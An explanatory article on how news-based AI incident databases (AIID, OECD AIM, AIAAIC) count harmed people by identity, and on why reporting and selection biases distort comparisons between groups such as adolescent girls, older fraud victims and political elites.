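# Reporting bias by identity in news-based AI incident datasets

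## How news becomes AI incident data, and what a count by identity contains

An AI incident dataset is a public list of events in which an AI system reportedly caused harm or nearly did. Entries include robotaxi collisions, wrongful arrests after false face matches, voice-cloning scams, fake nude images of classmates, and chatbot conversations that preceded a suicide. Many entries name the victims or at least describe what kind of people they were, so a researcher can count entries by identity category (age, gender, race, class, political role or nationality). The counts are harder to interpret than to make because almost every entry began as a news story, and harms that no journalist wrote about rarely get in.

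Public bodies collect reports of aviation accidents and adverse drug reactions, but no comparable system has developed for AI. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, gives two reasons, drawn from eight years of work on the AI Incident Database, which he founded. Companies know most about how their systems fail, but a plaintiff's lawyer would ask for any candid written record of harm in a product liability suit. Governments find it politically easier to collect data on security flaws than data that could add to the liabilities of powerful firms. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 do require certain companies to report the most serious incidents to the authorities. However, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that neither law requires publication, which leaves journalism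 as the main public record.

### Three datasets and their sources

McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018, and the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. Anyone can submit a source, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system played a meaningful causal role. They test for that role by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. "Alleged" means that the editors record what sources claim and do not rule on whether it is true. "Near harm" covers cases such as a voice-cloning scam that a bank employee stops just before the victim sends the money.

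The numbering had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026, according to Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*. The database holds slightly fewer incidents than that because editors retire some numbers when they merge duplicates. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies AIID entries by risk and severity, covers 1,600 incidents, a fair estimate of the database's size. The sources are mostly news articles, with some academic papers, court filings and social media posts. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, listed the web domains that had supplied the most AIID reports. All of them belonged to news outlets, and The Guardian ranked first with 143 reports.

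The second dataset, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Software does nearly all the work. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. Event Registry, a news intelligence platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of those harms.

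In early December 2026 the front page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards. That makes the AIM about twelve times the size of the AIID, but the comparison overstates the difference because many of the AIM's entries are hazards, which have no victims yet. Earlier in 2026 Mengesha and colleagues found 5,312 hazards and 9,218 incidents in the AIM. The OECD accurately calls the site an automated "media discourse monitor".

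The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent collection started by Charlie Pownall in 2019. It held 905 entries on 5 May 2024, compared with 657 in the AIID, by Agarwal and Nene's count. Its scope is wider because it covers controversies as well as harms; one entry concerns Adobe's use of competitors' images to train an image generator. AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event that "becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, so the repository excludes harms that never became public, however serious. Unlike the AIID, it also had no field for harmed parties, so the other two datasets are better suited to counts by identity.

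Agreement among the three datasets is weaker evidence than it looks. Mengesha and colleagues judge that the AIID and the AIM probably draw on substantially overlapping sources, and by May 2024 AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the AIID's incidents. If all three datasets show many victims from one group, that may be because they rely on the same newspapers.

### Incidents, reports and harmed parties

Each incident is one database entry. A report is a document, usually a news article, attached to an incident. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, downloaded the AIID in March 2025 and found 962 incidents with 4,743 reports, or about five per incident. The number of reports per incident ranged from 1 to 58, so counting reports instead of incidents by identity gives the most-reported incident 58 times the weight of an incident with one report.

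The harmed party is the person, group or thing named in an entry as harmed or nearly harmed. The AIID's editors use the field for people, but also for courts, companies and abstractions such as "epistemic integrity", so a count by age or gender can draw on only some of the entries.

A single incident can have one victim or thousands. In the summer of 2026, the AIID added one incident for a Somerset father who lost £140,000 to a deepfake investment advertisement and one for the wrongful banning of more than 8,000 Discord users by an automated moderation system. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses this difficulty in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities, relying in part on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused families of fraud. Editors could treat the scandal as one incident or each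 family's case as a separate incident, and the choice changes the count for every identity category those families belong to. Entries can also outnumber the cases they describe. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIM for chatbot-related self-harm in the United States in 2025, they found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general trend stories.

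### What a group's count is made of

Suppose a researcher counts the incidents whose harmed parties belong to a certain group. Four quantities lie behind the number. The first is the size of the group. Exposure is how many of its members come into contact with an AI system in a way that could harm them, and it enters the formula as a share of the group. The harm rate is the share of those exposed people who suffer harm. The reporting rate is the probability that a harm, once it has happened, ends up in the dataset. Multiplied together they give the count:

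count = group size × exposed share × harm rate × reporting rate

Dividing the count for group A by the count for group B gives a product of four ratios:

count A ÷ count B = (size A ÷ size B) × (exposed share A ÷ exposed share B) × (harm rate A ÷ harm rate B) × (reporting rate A ÷ reporting rate B)

The dataset provides only the left-hand side of the equation. A census often provides the ratio of group sizes, but the equation still has three unknowns. The table shows the consequence for invented groups of one million people each.

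| Group | Exposed people | Harm rate | Harms suffered | Reporting rate | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 200,000 | 1% | 2,000 | 1.5% | 30 |
| Twice the exposure | 400,000 | 1% | 4,000 | 1.5% | 60 |
| Twice the harm rate | 200,000 | 2% | 4,000 | 1.5% | 60 |
| Twice the reporting rate | 200,000 | 1% | 2,000 | 3% | 60 |
| Twice the harm rate, half the reporting rate | 200,000 | 2% | 4,000 | 0.75% | 30 |

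Three of these groups have 60 entries each, and nothing in the dataset distinguishes them, although one suffered no more harm than the comparison group. The group in the last row would attract no attention because its count equals the comparison group's, yet its members suffered twice as many harms.

The formula assumes that each recorded harm gets its own entry. When one entry covers thousands of people, as with the Discord bans, the count is correspondingly lower. A group whose members tend to be harmed many at a time, for instance by an algorithm that handles benefit claims, will have a lower count than a group whose members are scammed individually, even if both groups have the same number of people harmed.

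Mengesha and colleagues carried out this kind of separation for one real harm, comparing two years rather than groups, as the table does. They considered conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and estimated how many of them the chatbot mishandled by encouraging the idea or failing to discourage it. Using OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use, they estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, of which chatbots mishandled about 2.4 million and 4 million. The share mishandled therefore fell from roughly 60% to 33%, even though matching AIID entries rose sixfold, from 2 to 12. On these estimates, a mishandled conversation was about 3.6 times as likely to be recorded in the database in 2025 as in 2024.

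These numbers are rough. The researchers extended OpenAI's figures to every chatbot and rate their confidence as medium, and some of the 12 entries are safety tests or collective stories rather than individual cases. They also treated all conversations alike regardless of the user's age, which matters because most of the high-profile suicide cases involve teenagers. Teenagers may face more danger per conversation, they may use the riskier products more, or newspapers may be more willing to cover their cases. An estimate that pools all ages can't distinguish between these explanations.

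An advantage of comparisons over time, as Mengesha and colleagues note, is that a constant bias cancels out when an analyst measures the same thing in the same way at two dates. If a teenager's case always had twice the chance of coverage that a pensioner's had, that bias would cancel out of a trend among teenagers, but it would still distort any comparison of teenagers with pensioners by a factor of two.

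### The steps inside the reporting rate

The reporting rate is the product of several probabilities. Someone has to notice the harm and connect it with an AI system, and someone then has to complain or otherwise disclose it. A journalist has to cover it, and a contributor or a program has to collect the article. Finally, the entry has to record the victim's identity. Mengesha and colleagues describe a similar series of six filters: detection, attribution to AI, recording, disclosure, capture by the database, and fit with the database's scope. They have no filter for identity because they study totals. A count by group needs one, because an entry that mentions only "scam victims" adds nothing to the tally for older people, even if every victim was over seventy.

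A harm must pass each step to reach the next, so the probabilities multiply, and so do any relative differences between groups. For example, two groups might each suffer 10,000 harms. In the first, people notice half of the harms and complain about 20% of those they notice; journalists cover 10% of the complaints, and the database collects half of the covered cases. That leaves 50 entries. In the second group, each of those chances is 30% higher (65%, 26%, 13% and 65%), which leaves about 143 entries. The second group therefore has 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3, or 2.86, times as many entries for the same number of harms. If identity were also 30% more likely to be recorded for the second group, the ratio would be 3.71.

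Modest differences compound across the steps. Even a 10% advantage for one group at each of four steps produces a 1.46-fold gap. Differences can also offset each other. A group might complain less often but attract more coverage when it does, and a 30% advantage at two steps cancels a 30% advantage for the other group at the remaining two. A study of one step therefore cannot show which group the whole process favours. The chain is a simplification, because reporters find some cases through court files or their own tests of a product, without any complaint from a victim.

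A single step in collecting reports can shift a count considerably, as happened with Kosovo. Reports of AI-manipulated media around an election there led Atherton, who edits the AIID, to search the local press, including older stories. About 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. But the search also found events that the international press had largely ignored, so the Kosovo figure may reflect undercounting in countries where nobody has searched more than exaggeration in Kosovo.

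### Selection bias and description bias

Researchers who study protest faced this problem long before AI incident datasets existed, because they have often relied on newspaper archives for their lists of demonstrations and strikes. In 2004, Jennifer Earl, Andrew Martin, John McCarthy and Sarah Soule reviewed that practice in *The Use of Newspaper Data in the Study of Collective Action* and separated two sources of error. Selection bias distorts which events newspapers cover, and description bias distorts how they report those events.

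Both ideas apply to AI incidents with little change. Selection bias can arise at each stage before a harm becomes an entry, because people may not notice it or complain about it, news outlets may not cover it, and databases may not collect the coverage. Atherton and McGregor expect this bias to favour wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and stories in English, and to work against marginalised groups and harms inside private organisations. They have read thousands of these stories, so their judgement is informed, but it is not a measurement and doesn't establish the net effect on any particular group. For example, older fraud victims in a rich English-speaking country might get more coverage because of where they live but less because of their age.

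Description bias concerns the entries that do exist, and a count by identity depends on whether they mention the victim's identity and in what terms. Two AIM entries dated 1 December 2026, both about fake images of actors, show how uneven this can be. In the first, the images showed the South Korean stars Ji Chang-wook, a man, and Kim Ji-won, a woman, as a couple, and the AIM's software listed the affected stakeholders as workers and women. In the second, a fake picture showed the Egyptian actress Nabila Ebeid in poor health and unable to stand unaided, and the software listed the general public. A count of women in the AIM would include the first entry and miss the second, although the only direct victim in the second was a woman.

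The two biases look identical in the finished count, since each appears as a missing victim, but they need different remedies. An analyst can find many errors of description by reading the attached articles. To find events that no article covered, the analyst needs a source outside the news, such as a survey or an official register.

### How people use the counts

Much of this data is intended for policymakers. The OECD built the AIM to supply evidence for AI policy, and its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the AIM's contents into 14 themes, including child safety, and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. The report presents media-reported incidents as a guide to the types, frequency and impact of AI harms, but more carefully describes the trends themselves as patterns in media coverage. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also aims to inform policymaking,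 and warns that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable. Such warnings are not always repeated when the numbers are reused. The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, takes its yearly incident totals from the AIID, and charts such as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* then present those totals to a general audience.

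The AIID's leaders have made both strong and cautious statements about its data. McGregor calls the database "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world". In the editorial guide, Atherton and McGregor ask researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible figure for exposure and a clear account of coverage bias. The cautious statement better reflects what the data can support, but demand for a measure like the one McGregor describes is strong. Of 44 AI risk and safety professionals whom Mengesha and colleagues surveyed, 95% said they would use other people's estimates of incident trends if the methods were sound. Practitioners' intended uses included government research, advocacy and revisions to the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

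Most of these uses rely on totals and themes, and fewer explicitly compare identity groups. But child safety is already a theme, and the AIM labels entries with terms such as "children", "women" and "workers", so it is easy to go from a label to a claim about who is most at risk. The right response depends on which of the four ratios explains a high count. If a group has more contact with a system, a regulator might restrict access or deployment. If the system fails that group more often, its makers have to fix it. If the group's harms are just more likely to be reported, neither measure addresses the gap, and it is more urgent to look for victims elsewhere whom the press has missed.

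## What the datasets show about who is harmed

Researchers who count harmed groups in AI incident datasets rank them differently. Race came first in the early counts, but in a 2026 analysis, age and political identity appeared about as often as race and gender. A team that sorted victims by their relationship to the AI system found that incidents harmed the general public slightly more often than the system's users. Much of the disagreement comes from how each team defined groups and chose incidents, so the rankings would differ even if journalists covered every harm.

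### Identity categories and their intersections

Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time*, give the most detailed breakdown. They used a large language model and a structured set of written coding rules to analyse 5,300 reports on 1,200 AIID incidents. They identified 1,513 harmed subjects, about 1.3 per incident, and the identity categories of each. They put the accuracy at 98%, but this measures only how well the model read the articles, which may not represent the harms accurately.

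Bogucka and colleagues criticise AI risk assessments for usually considering identity categories separately and, when combining them, looking almost exclusively at race and gender. They found that age and political identity appear in documented harms at rates comparable to those two. When categories are combined, they report that harm is "amplified up to three times" for adolescent girls, lower-class people of colour and upper-class political elites. The last group suggests that people can have a high count without being socially disadvantaged, since fame itself attracts deepfakes.

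The paper's abstract reports a threefold excess but does not define the baseline. It also does not explain how the paper assigns a class or political identity to victims, or mention any adjustment for reporting bias.

The same number of harmed adolescent girls can produce different ratios depending on the baseline. In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 harmed subjects, 200 are adolescents, 300 are female and 180 are both. If age and gender were unrelated, 20% of the 300 female subjects, or 60, would be adolescents, so the actual number is three times the expected one. If adolescent girls make up 5% of residents, their 18% share of the subjects is 3.6 times their share of the population. If the other 20 adolescents are boys, there are nine girls for every boy.

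The baseline for political elites, at least, is probably not the general population. Presidents, ministers, national legislators and their challengers make up well under one in a thousand residents. At three times that share, they would account for fewer than five of the 1,513 subjects, which is implausibly low for a database with so many political deepfakes. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) coded 499 generative AI incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC and found political manipulation or interference in 95.

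The baseline is therefore more likely to come from inside the dataset, like the 60 in the example. A ratio against such a baseline shows which identities tend to occur together among recorded victims. It doesn't measure an adolescent girl's risk relative to anyone else's, and differences in reporting could raise it as easily as differences in harm. Bogucka and colleagues argue that intersectional assessment would better capture how harms are "produced and distributed across social groups", but a count of documented incidents can't establish this. Their practical recommendation needs less evidence, because harms to these groups are plainly on record and an assessor who examined only race and gender would overlook some of them.

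### Race, gender and age in earlier counts

Some of the first figures came from *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms*, an AI Incident Database blog post also published in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. The figures are based on a coding scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Most incidents in the database at the time did not affect all demographic groups evenly. Among those incidents, harm differed by race in 30% and by sex in 19%. Both percentages exclude incidents that affected all groups evenly, so they overstate how often race or sex mattered in the database as a whole.

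Shams, Zowghi and Bano (2024), in *AI for All*, used a four-question decision tree to judge whether each of the 551 incidents in the AIID in July 2023 concerned diversity and inclusion. Incidents that affected no people counted as unrelated. Those that affected people and explicitly mentioned an attribute such as race, age, religion, disability or political ideology counted as related. If an incident affected people but mentioned no such attribute, the researchers looked for signs of unfairness, then for indirect clues such as a victim's name, and if they found either, they classified the incident as needing more information. In total, 189 incidents were related, 282 were unrelated and 80 needed more information.

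They then applied the tree to the first 310 of the 575 incidents they had collected from AIAAIC, and classed 144 as related. The table gives the number of incidents for each attribute, with the share of all incidents examined in brackets. An incident can count under several attributes. For example, one about a Google tool that gave higher toxicity scores to text mentioning certain groups was counted under race, gender, sexual orientation and religion.

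| Attribute | AIID (551 incidents) | AIAAIC (310 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 78 (14.2%) | 62 (20.0%) |
| Gender | 60 (10.9%) | 36 (11.6%) |
| Age | 24 (4.4%) | 40 (12.9%) |
| Geographic location | 21 (3.8%) | 23 (7.4%) |
| Socio-economic status | 20 (3.6%) | 26 (8.4%) |

Race is the most common category in both databases. Gender has almost the same share in each, but age is about three times as common in AIAAIC as in the AIID, even though the same researcher applied the same rules to both. Some of the gap may reflect which entries came first, because the 310 AIAAIC incidents weren't a random sample of that database. Even so, the choice of database changes the ranking, with age far below gender in the AIID but above it in AIAAIC.

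How researchers divide categories also affects their ranking. In AIAAIC, Shams and colleagues counted 36 incidents under ethnicity, separately from race. A combined category would have between 62 and 98 incidents, depending on how many were counted under both.

The order of the lower-ranked attributes deserves little weight. When a second researcher independently classified the first 100 AIID incidents, the two disagreed on 26, and the first author later changed 45 classifications and then another 17. The differences between age, location and socio-economic status in the AIID are only one to four incidents, much smaller than the number of classifications disputed or changed. Shams and colleagues also describe the counts as evidence of discrimination, but once an incident mentions an attribute, their decision tree doesn't test whether discrimination occurred. A story can mention someone's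 age even if it had nothing to do with the harm.

### Users, bystanders and vulnerable people

Richards and colleagues sorted the victims in their 962 AIID incidents mainly by role. They derived eight categories from the database's harmed-party tags and incident descriptions, and an incident could fall into several. The public was harmed in 39% of incidents, users in 35% and vulnerable individuals in 34%.

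The definitions are narrower than the names suggest. "Public" covers people harmed during ordinary civic life that they could not opt out of, such as walking down a street or visiting a hospital, and people defrauded by scammers. "Vulnerable" requires that the harm result from a protected characteristic, a term the researchers extend to include poverty. If a robotaxi happens to hit a pensioner, she would count only as public, but if scammers target her because of her age, she would also count as vulnerable. The vulnerable category comes closest to a count by identity, but it combines children, older people, poor people and ethnic minorities in a single figure, so it can't show which of them appear most often.

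Tesla crashes account for 41 of the incidents that harmed users, or roughly one in eight, so one company's products can noticeably enlarge a category. Richards and colleagues present their percentages as describing the AIID rather than AI harm in general, partly because news coverage may favour some harmed groups over others.

Li and colleagues found a larger gap between users and everyone else, with most of their 499 generative AI incidents harming people, organisations or communities that had not deliberately interacted with the system. They contrast this with Velázquez and colleagues (2024), who analysed 639 incident reports covering all kinds of AI and found that the vast majority of incidents harmed the person using the system. Deepfakes probably explain much of the reversal, because the person shown in a fake video rarely made it. But Velázquez and colleagues classified their reports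 with language models, while Li and colleagues coded theirs by hand, so the kind of AI involved may not account for the whole difference.

### Children

The largest study of a single identity group is about children. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 incidents in which AI played a material part and someone under 18 suffered harm or faced a credible risk of it. Of these, 1,143 came from the AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. For each incident, the researchers recorded one harm to the individual child and one wider harm to society, where the reporting allowed.

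Harms to children's dignity and social identity were the most common individual type, with 475 incidents, followed by psychological harms with 409. Within the dignity category, 316 incidents involved sexualisation, meaning AI-generated or manipulated sexual depictions of minors. Another 131 involved sexual exploitation, such as distributing or selling these images. Together these make up a third of the collection. Compulsive use accounted for 79 incidents and self-harm for 69.

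This pattern fits Bogucka and colleagues' results, in which adolescent girls feature prominently. The victims in the best-known school cases are girls. In Almendralejo, Spain, for example, students used a "nudification" app on photographs of female classmates in 2023. But Jiao and colleagues did not record the victims' gender or country, or whether the victims had used the system themselves. They also had no comparison group of adults, so their data can't show whether AI harms girls more often than boys, or children more often than adults.

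Jiao and colleagues caution that their figures cover only harms that were publicly reported. Dependence on a chatbot and gradual manipulation develop in private and rarely produce a single event for a journalist to write about, so the researchers expect these harms to be undercounted. They reject the conclusion that sexualisation outweighs these slower harms. Undercounting them could also distort counts by gender. If boys suffer more from compulsive use than from fake nudes, a collection that misses compulsive use will undercount harmed boys.

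### Why the rankings differ

One incident can illustrate most of the differences between the studies. Reports emerged in October 2023 that students at Westfield High School in New Jersey had circulated AI-generated nude images of female classmates. Richards and colleagues would class the girls as vulnerable, because they are children, and as members of the public, because they cannot avoid going to school. Li and colleagues would class them as individuals beyond the end user. Jiao and colleagues would record the sexualisation of a minor, but not the girls' gender. Bogucka and colleagues would presumably count them at the intersection of adolescent and female. Shams and colleagues collected their AIID data three months too early to include the case.

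The period matters because the database has changed a lot. At least 649 of Bogucka and colleagues' 1,200 incidents, more than half, entered the AIID after Shams and colleagues had collected their 551. By then generative AI was in wide use. Impersonation or identity theft was the most frequent specific harm among Li and colleagues' incidents, with 108 cases, ahead of political manipulation. Political identity and age were likely to move up the rankings as fake videos of candidates and fake nudes of teenagers were added to the older stories about biased algorithms and mistaken face matches.

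Differences in definitions could also have produced some of this shift. Shams and colleagues listed political ideology among their attributes, but not political office, so they might not have counted a fake video of a prime minister, while Bogucka and colleagues have a category for political elites. Li and colleagues recorded society as the party that suffered political and economic harms in all but one case.

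Definitions can also matter when the database and the period are the same. In April 2026, the month Bogucka and colleagues released their paper, the documentation company Paligo published *The Anatomy of Harmful AI*, an analysis of 1,406 AIID incidents recorded up to March, as PPC Land (2026) reported. Paligo reported that more than a quarter of the incidents affected the general public, with no specific group targeted. Where AI harmed one group more than another, the most common basis was race or ethnicity. Paligo filled gaps in the database's labels with keyword searches, so its figures are weak evidence, but they don't necessarily contradict Bogucka and colleagues, who looked at who the victims were rather than which traits were linked to unequal harm. A face recognition system that fails more often on dark skin counts under race in both analyses. A deepfake of a president has a victim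 with a political identity, but it doesn't show that AI treats presidents unequally.

The unit of counting can also change the results. The AI Incident Database's *Women and girls* page lists 57 reports for the Westfield incident, while its separate *Women* page lists 34 for Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which reportedly learned to favour male applicants. A count of reports would therefore give the school case over one and a half times the weight of the hiring tool, but the difference isn't a reliable measure of press interest. One prolific contributor told Richards and colleagues that he or she stopped adding articles to an incident when they no longer contained anything new, or when time ran out. Because the pages are separate, an analyst who counts only the label "women" will also miss the schoolgirls in the Westfield incident.

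Bogucka and colleagues' count of harmed subjects avoids this weighting by reports, but it may not be a count of people. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites the April paper and uses the term "AI subject" for anyone or anything that a system's use affects, so whole groups and organisations qualify as well as individual people. If the 1,513 subjects follow that definition, a year group of schoolgirls could count as one subject, the same as a single senator.

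### Choosing a reference population

To find out which groups are over-represented, an analyst has to compare each group's share of the victims with its share of a reference population, and the choice of population can reverse the answer. A ranking by number of incidents would not show this, even if every team agreed on categories and units.

In a hypothetical country, teenagers are 8% of residents but 30% of a companion chatbot's users. They use it for shorter periods than adults do, so they account for 20% of the hours of use. An incident database has 100 entries about harm to the chatbot's users, and 20 of the victims are teenagers.

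| Reference population | Teenagers' share | Teenagers' share of victims | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All residents | 8% | 20% | 2.5 |
| All users of the chatbot | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |
| All hours of use | 20% | 20% | 1.0 |

A campaigner could say that teenagers appear among the victims 2.5 times as often as their share of the population predicts, and the company could reply that they appear a third less often than their share of users predicts. Both would be correct, because teenagers make up 30% of users but only 8% of residents. Their share of users is therefore 3.75 times their share of residents, and 0.67 × 3.75 gives 2.5. Using users instead of residents as the baseline removes this difference in exposure, but the remaining 0.67 still combines the harm rate with the reporting rate. It equals teenagers' relative risk (their true rate of harm divided by the rate for all users) only if harms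 to teenagers are as likely to reach the database as harms to users in general.

The right comparison depends on the question. A health service planning support for victims needs to know how harm is distributed among residents. A regulator deciding whether a product is unusually dangerous for teenagers needs the comparison with users, or with hours of use if longer conversations carry more risk.

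For many deepfake harms, user figures are the wrong measure of who was at risk. The girls at Westfield didn't need to use an image generator to become its victims. Anyone whose photograph a classmate could obtain was at risk, which at most schools means nearly every pupil. Most of the generative AI incidents that Li and colleagues studied harmed people who had not interacted with the system, so statistics on who uses generative AI are a poor guide to who was exposed to these harms.

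Mengesha and colleagues argue that because so many AI harms go unreported, even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most types of harm. A lower bound helps with estimating totals, but it can't show which group is harmed more, because it doesn't limit how many cases are missing from each group's count.

No single reference population suits a count across a whole database. A police face recognition system can harm the people whose photographs officers search for or might match by mistake, a welfare algorithm can harm claimants, and a voice-cloning scam can harm anyone with a telephone. The identity counts by Shams and colleagues and by Bogucka and colleagues pool all such cases. Separating the types of harm would allow a suitable comparison for each, but the counts would soon become small. Richards and colleagues found 44 incidents involving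 scams among the AIID incidents with no known developer or deployer. Dividing those 44 by age group, gender and class would leave only a handful in most combinations.

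## Which harms are noticed and complained about

Several steps in the reporting rate come before a journalist hears of a harm, and most losses to ordinary fraud never get past them. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, analysed three surveys for the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and found that only 4.8% of victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies. If AI harms resemble fraud in this respect, news-based datasets start from a small share of events, and which identities appear in that share depends partly on who speaks up.

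### The filters and the incidents that pass them

The first four of the six filters that Mengesha and colleagues describe apply before a database can pick up a report. Someone must be able to notice the harm (detection) and must recognise it as an AI failure (attribution). A record must survive (recording) and reach a person who reports it (disclosure). Mengesha and colleagues also sketch three kinds of incident, grouped by how likely they are to pass all six filters.

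| Chance of inclusion | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | Sudden, dramatic, plainly AI-related harm to an individual who has resources, speaks English and speaks out | A US chatbot's shocking answer goes viral and the company responds; a regulator investigates a fatal robotaxi crash |
| Moderate | Harm that people can detect and record but have trouble attributing or disclosing | A bias case that goes to court; a terrorism case that officials keep quiet for security reasons |
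| Low | Slow, diffuse harm to marginalised or remote people, with little institutional record | A credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises certain postcodes, and its owner replaces it before anyone names the pattern |

These profiles are expert judgements, not measured probabilities. They also combine the type of harm with the type of victim, so they can't show which matters more. A robotaxi that killed a homeless pedestrian would prompt an official investigation despite the victim's poverty, while a well-paid professional overcharged by a credit model might never find out. Even within one type of harm, the chance of inclusion can depend on the outcome. Mengesha and colleagues give a chatbot's bad reply about self-harm a low chance of inclusion unless physical harm follows.

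### Noticing a harm and linking it to AI

A rejected job applicant may not know that software ranked her application, and if she does, she usually can't see how it ranked anyone else's. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) points out that individuals bear the harm of discrimination, but the usual tests of fairness compare groups. One person can't tell whether a bad experience was isolated or part of a pattern. The paper proposes databases to which individuals report bad experiences directly, and an algorithm that looks for groups with disproportionate harm. The algorithm correctly identified such groups from fairly few reports when tested on vaccine incident reports and mortgage decisions. However, the method depends on people reporting a bad experience before they know that it belongs to a pattern.

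Harms that only a comparison would reveal tend to go unnoticed, whichever group suffers them. An algorithm that marks down older applicants is as hard to spot from a single rejection letter as one that marks down women. Identity affects which harms are noticed when one group suffers more harms of this kind than another, or has fewer ways to compare experiences. Members of a trade union or a professional network might discover that the same employer turned all of them down, while isolated applicants would not.

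Even attentive families cannot see some harms. Jiao and colleagues include the FTC's 2023 action against Amazon, which had kept children's Alexa voice recordings after parents asked the company to delete them. Parents had no easy way to check Amazon's servers, but the FTC had the legal power to do so, and its action put the case on the public record.

Victims can also know they were harmed without knowing that AI was involved. A grandmother who sends money after hearing a cloned voice might tell the police only that the caller sounded like her grandson. If the police record a telephone scam, the case will be counted as fraud, and searches for AI incidents will not find it. Older people could therefore be missing from AI incident data even if they report the crime as often as anyone else. Harm can also be wrongly attributed to AI. A politician embarrassed by a genuine recording has a reason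 to call it a deepfake, and if a news story repeats the accusation, a dataset could count the politician as a victim of AI harm.

### Keeping a record and telling someone

A chatbot conversation leaves a log that relatives or lawyers may later find, but the only record of a telephone call is often the victim's memory. Institutions keep better records but have reasons not to share them. Mengesha and colleagues list both missing records and incentives for non-disclosure among the factors that lower the chance of inclusion. For example, a company might settle a claim on condition that the claimant stays silent, and a claimant who needs the money has more reason to accept.

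Whether a harm is reported depends less on the victim's circumstances when professionals do the reporting. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that the US aviation authority's reporting systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff are among those who file these reports, so the systems don't rely on passengers to complain. AI has few equivalents outside areas such as vehicle crashes, so disclosure usually depends on the person harmed or on someone willing to speak for them.

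Shame discourages some victims from speaking. People at FTC workshops said that victims are generally embarrassed to report fraud, and sexual images presumably make this worse, because a complaint tells more people that the images exist. But shame can prevent a harm from coming to light only if the victim can keep it private. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, where students made fake nudes of their classmates, the images circulated in messaging groups, so other people could raise the alarm. If a blackmailer privately threatens a boy with a fake image, the boy can keep it secret, so incident data could miss boys harmed in this way, as well as those harmed by compulsive use.

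Deepfakes of public figures are easier to notice and challenge. A deepfake of a minister is meant for a large audience, so journalists may see it before the minister does, and a press office can confirm within hours that it is fake. Denying it carries little risk for the minister and may win sympathy. These advantages, and the fact that fame attracts deepfakes, could help explain the high count that Bogucka and colleagues found for political elites.

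Children depend on adults to notice and report harm. Jiao and colleagues note that the harmed child is often not the person who accepted the terms of service, set up the system or can seek a remedy. A child whose parents don't notice the harm or don't believe the child's account has little chance of appearing in a dataset. But a child with determined parents may have better advocates than most adults do. Parents can go to the school, the police, a lawyer and a newspaper, while a lonely pensioner may have nobody who would do the same. Being a child can therefore make a victim either more or less visible. Class probably matters too, since a lawsuit takes time and either money or a lawyer who expects to win.

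### Which fraud victims complain

The best measurements of who complains come from fraud cases, because investigators sometimes obtain a list of everyone who lost money. Fraud is also similar to one important kind of AI harm, since victims of deepfake investment advertisements can turn to the same banks and agencies as other fraud victims.

In Anderson's surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017, about 45% of victims complained to someone beyond family and friends, but usually to the seller or manufacturer (30%) or to a bank or other payment company (12%) rather than to the authorities. Recent surveys by AP-NORC and Gallup, reported in *Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026), also found that few victims had told the federal government or the local police. Many victims in the Gallup survey thought that reporting would not help them get their money back.

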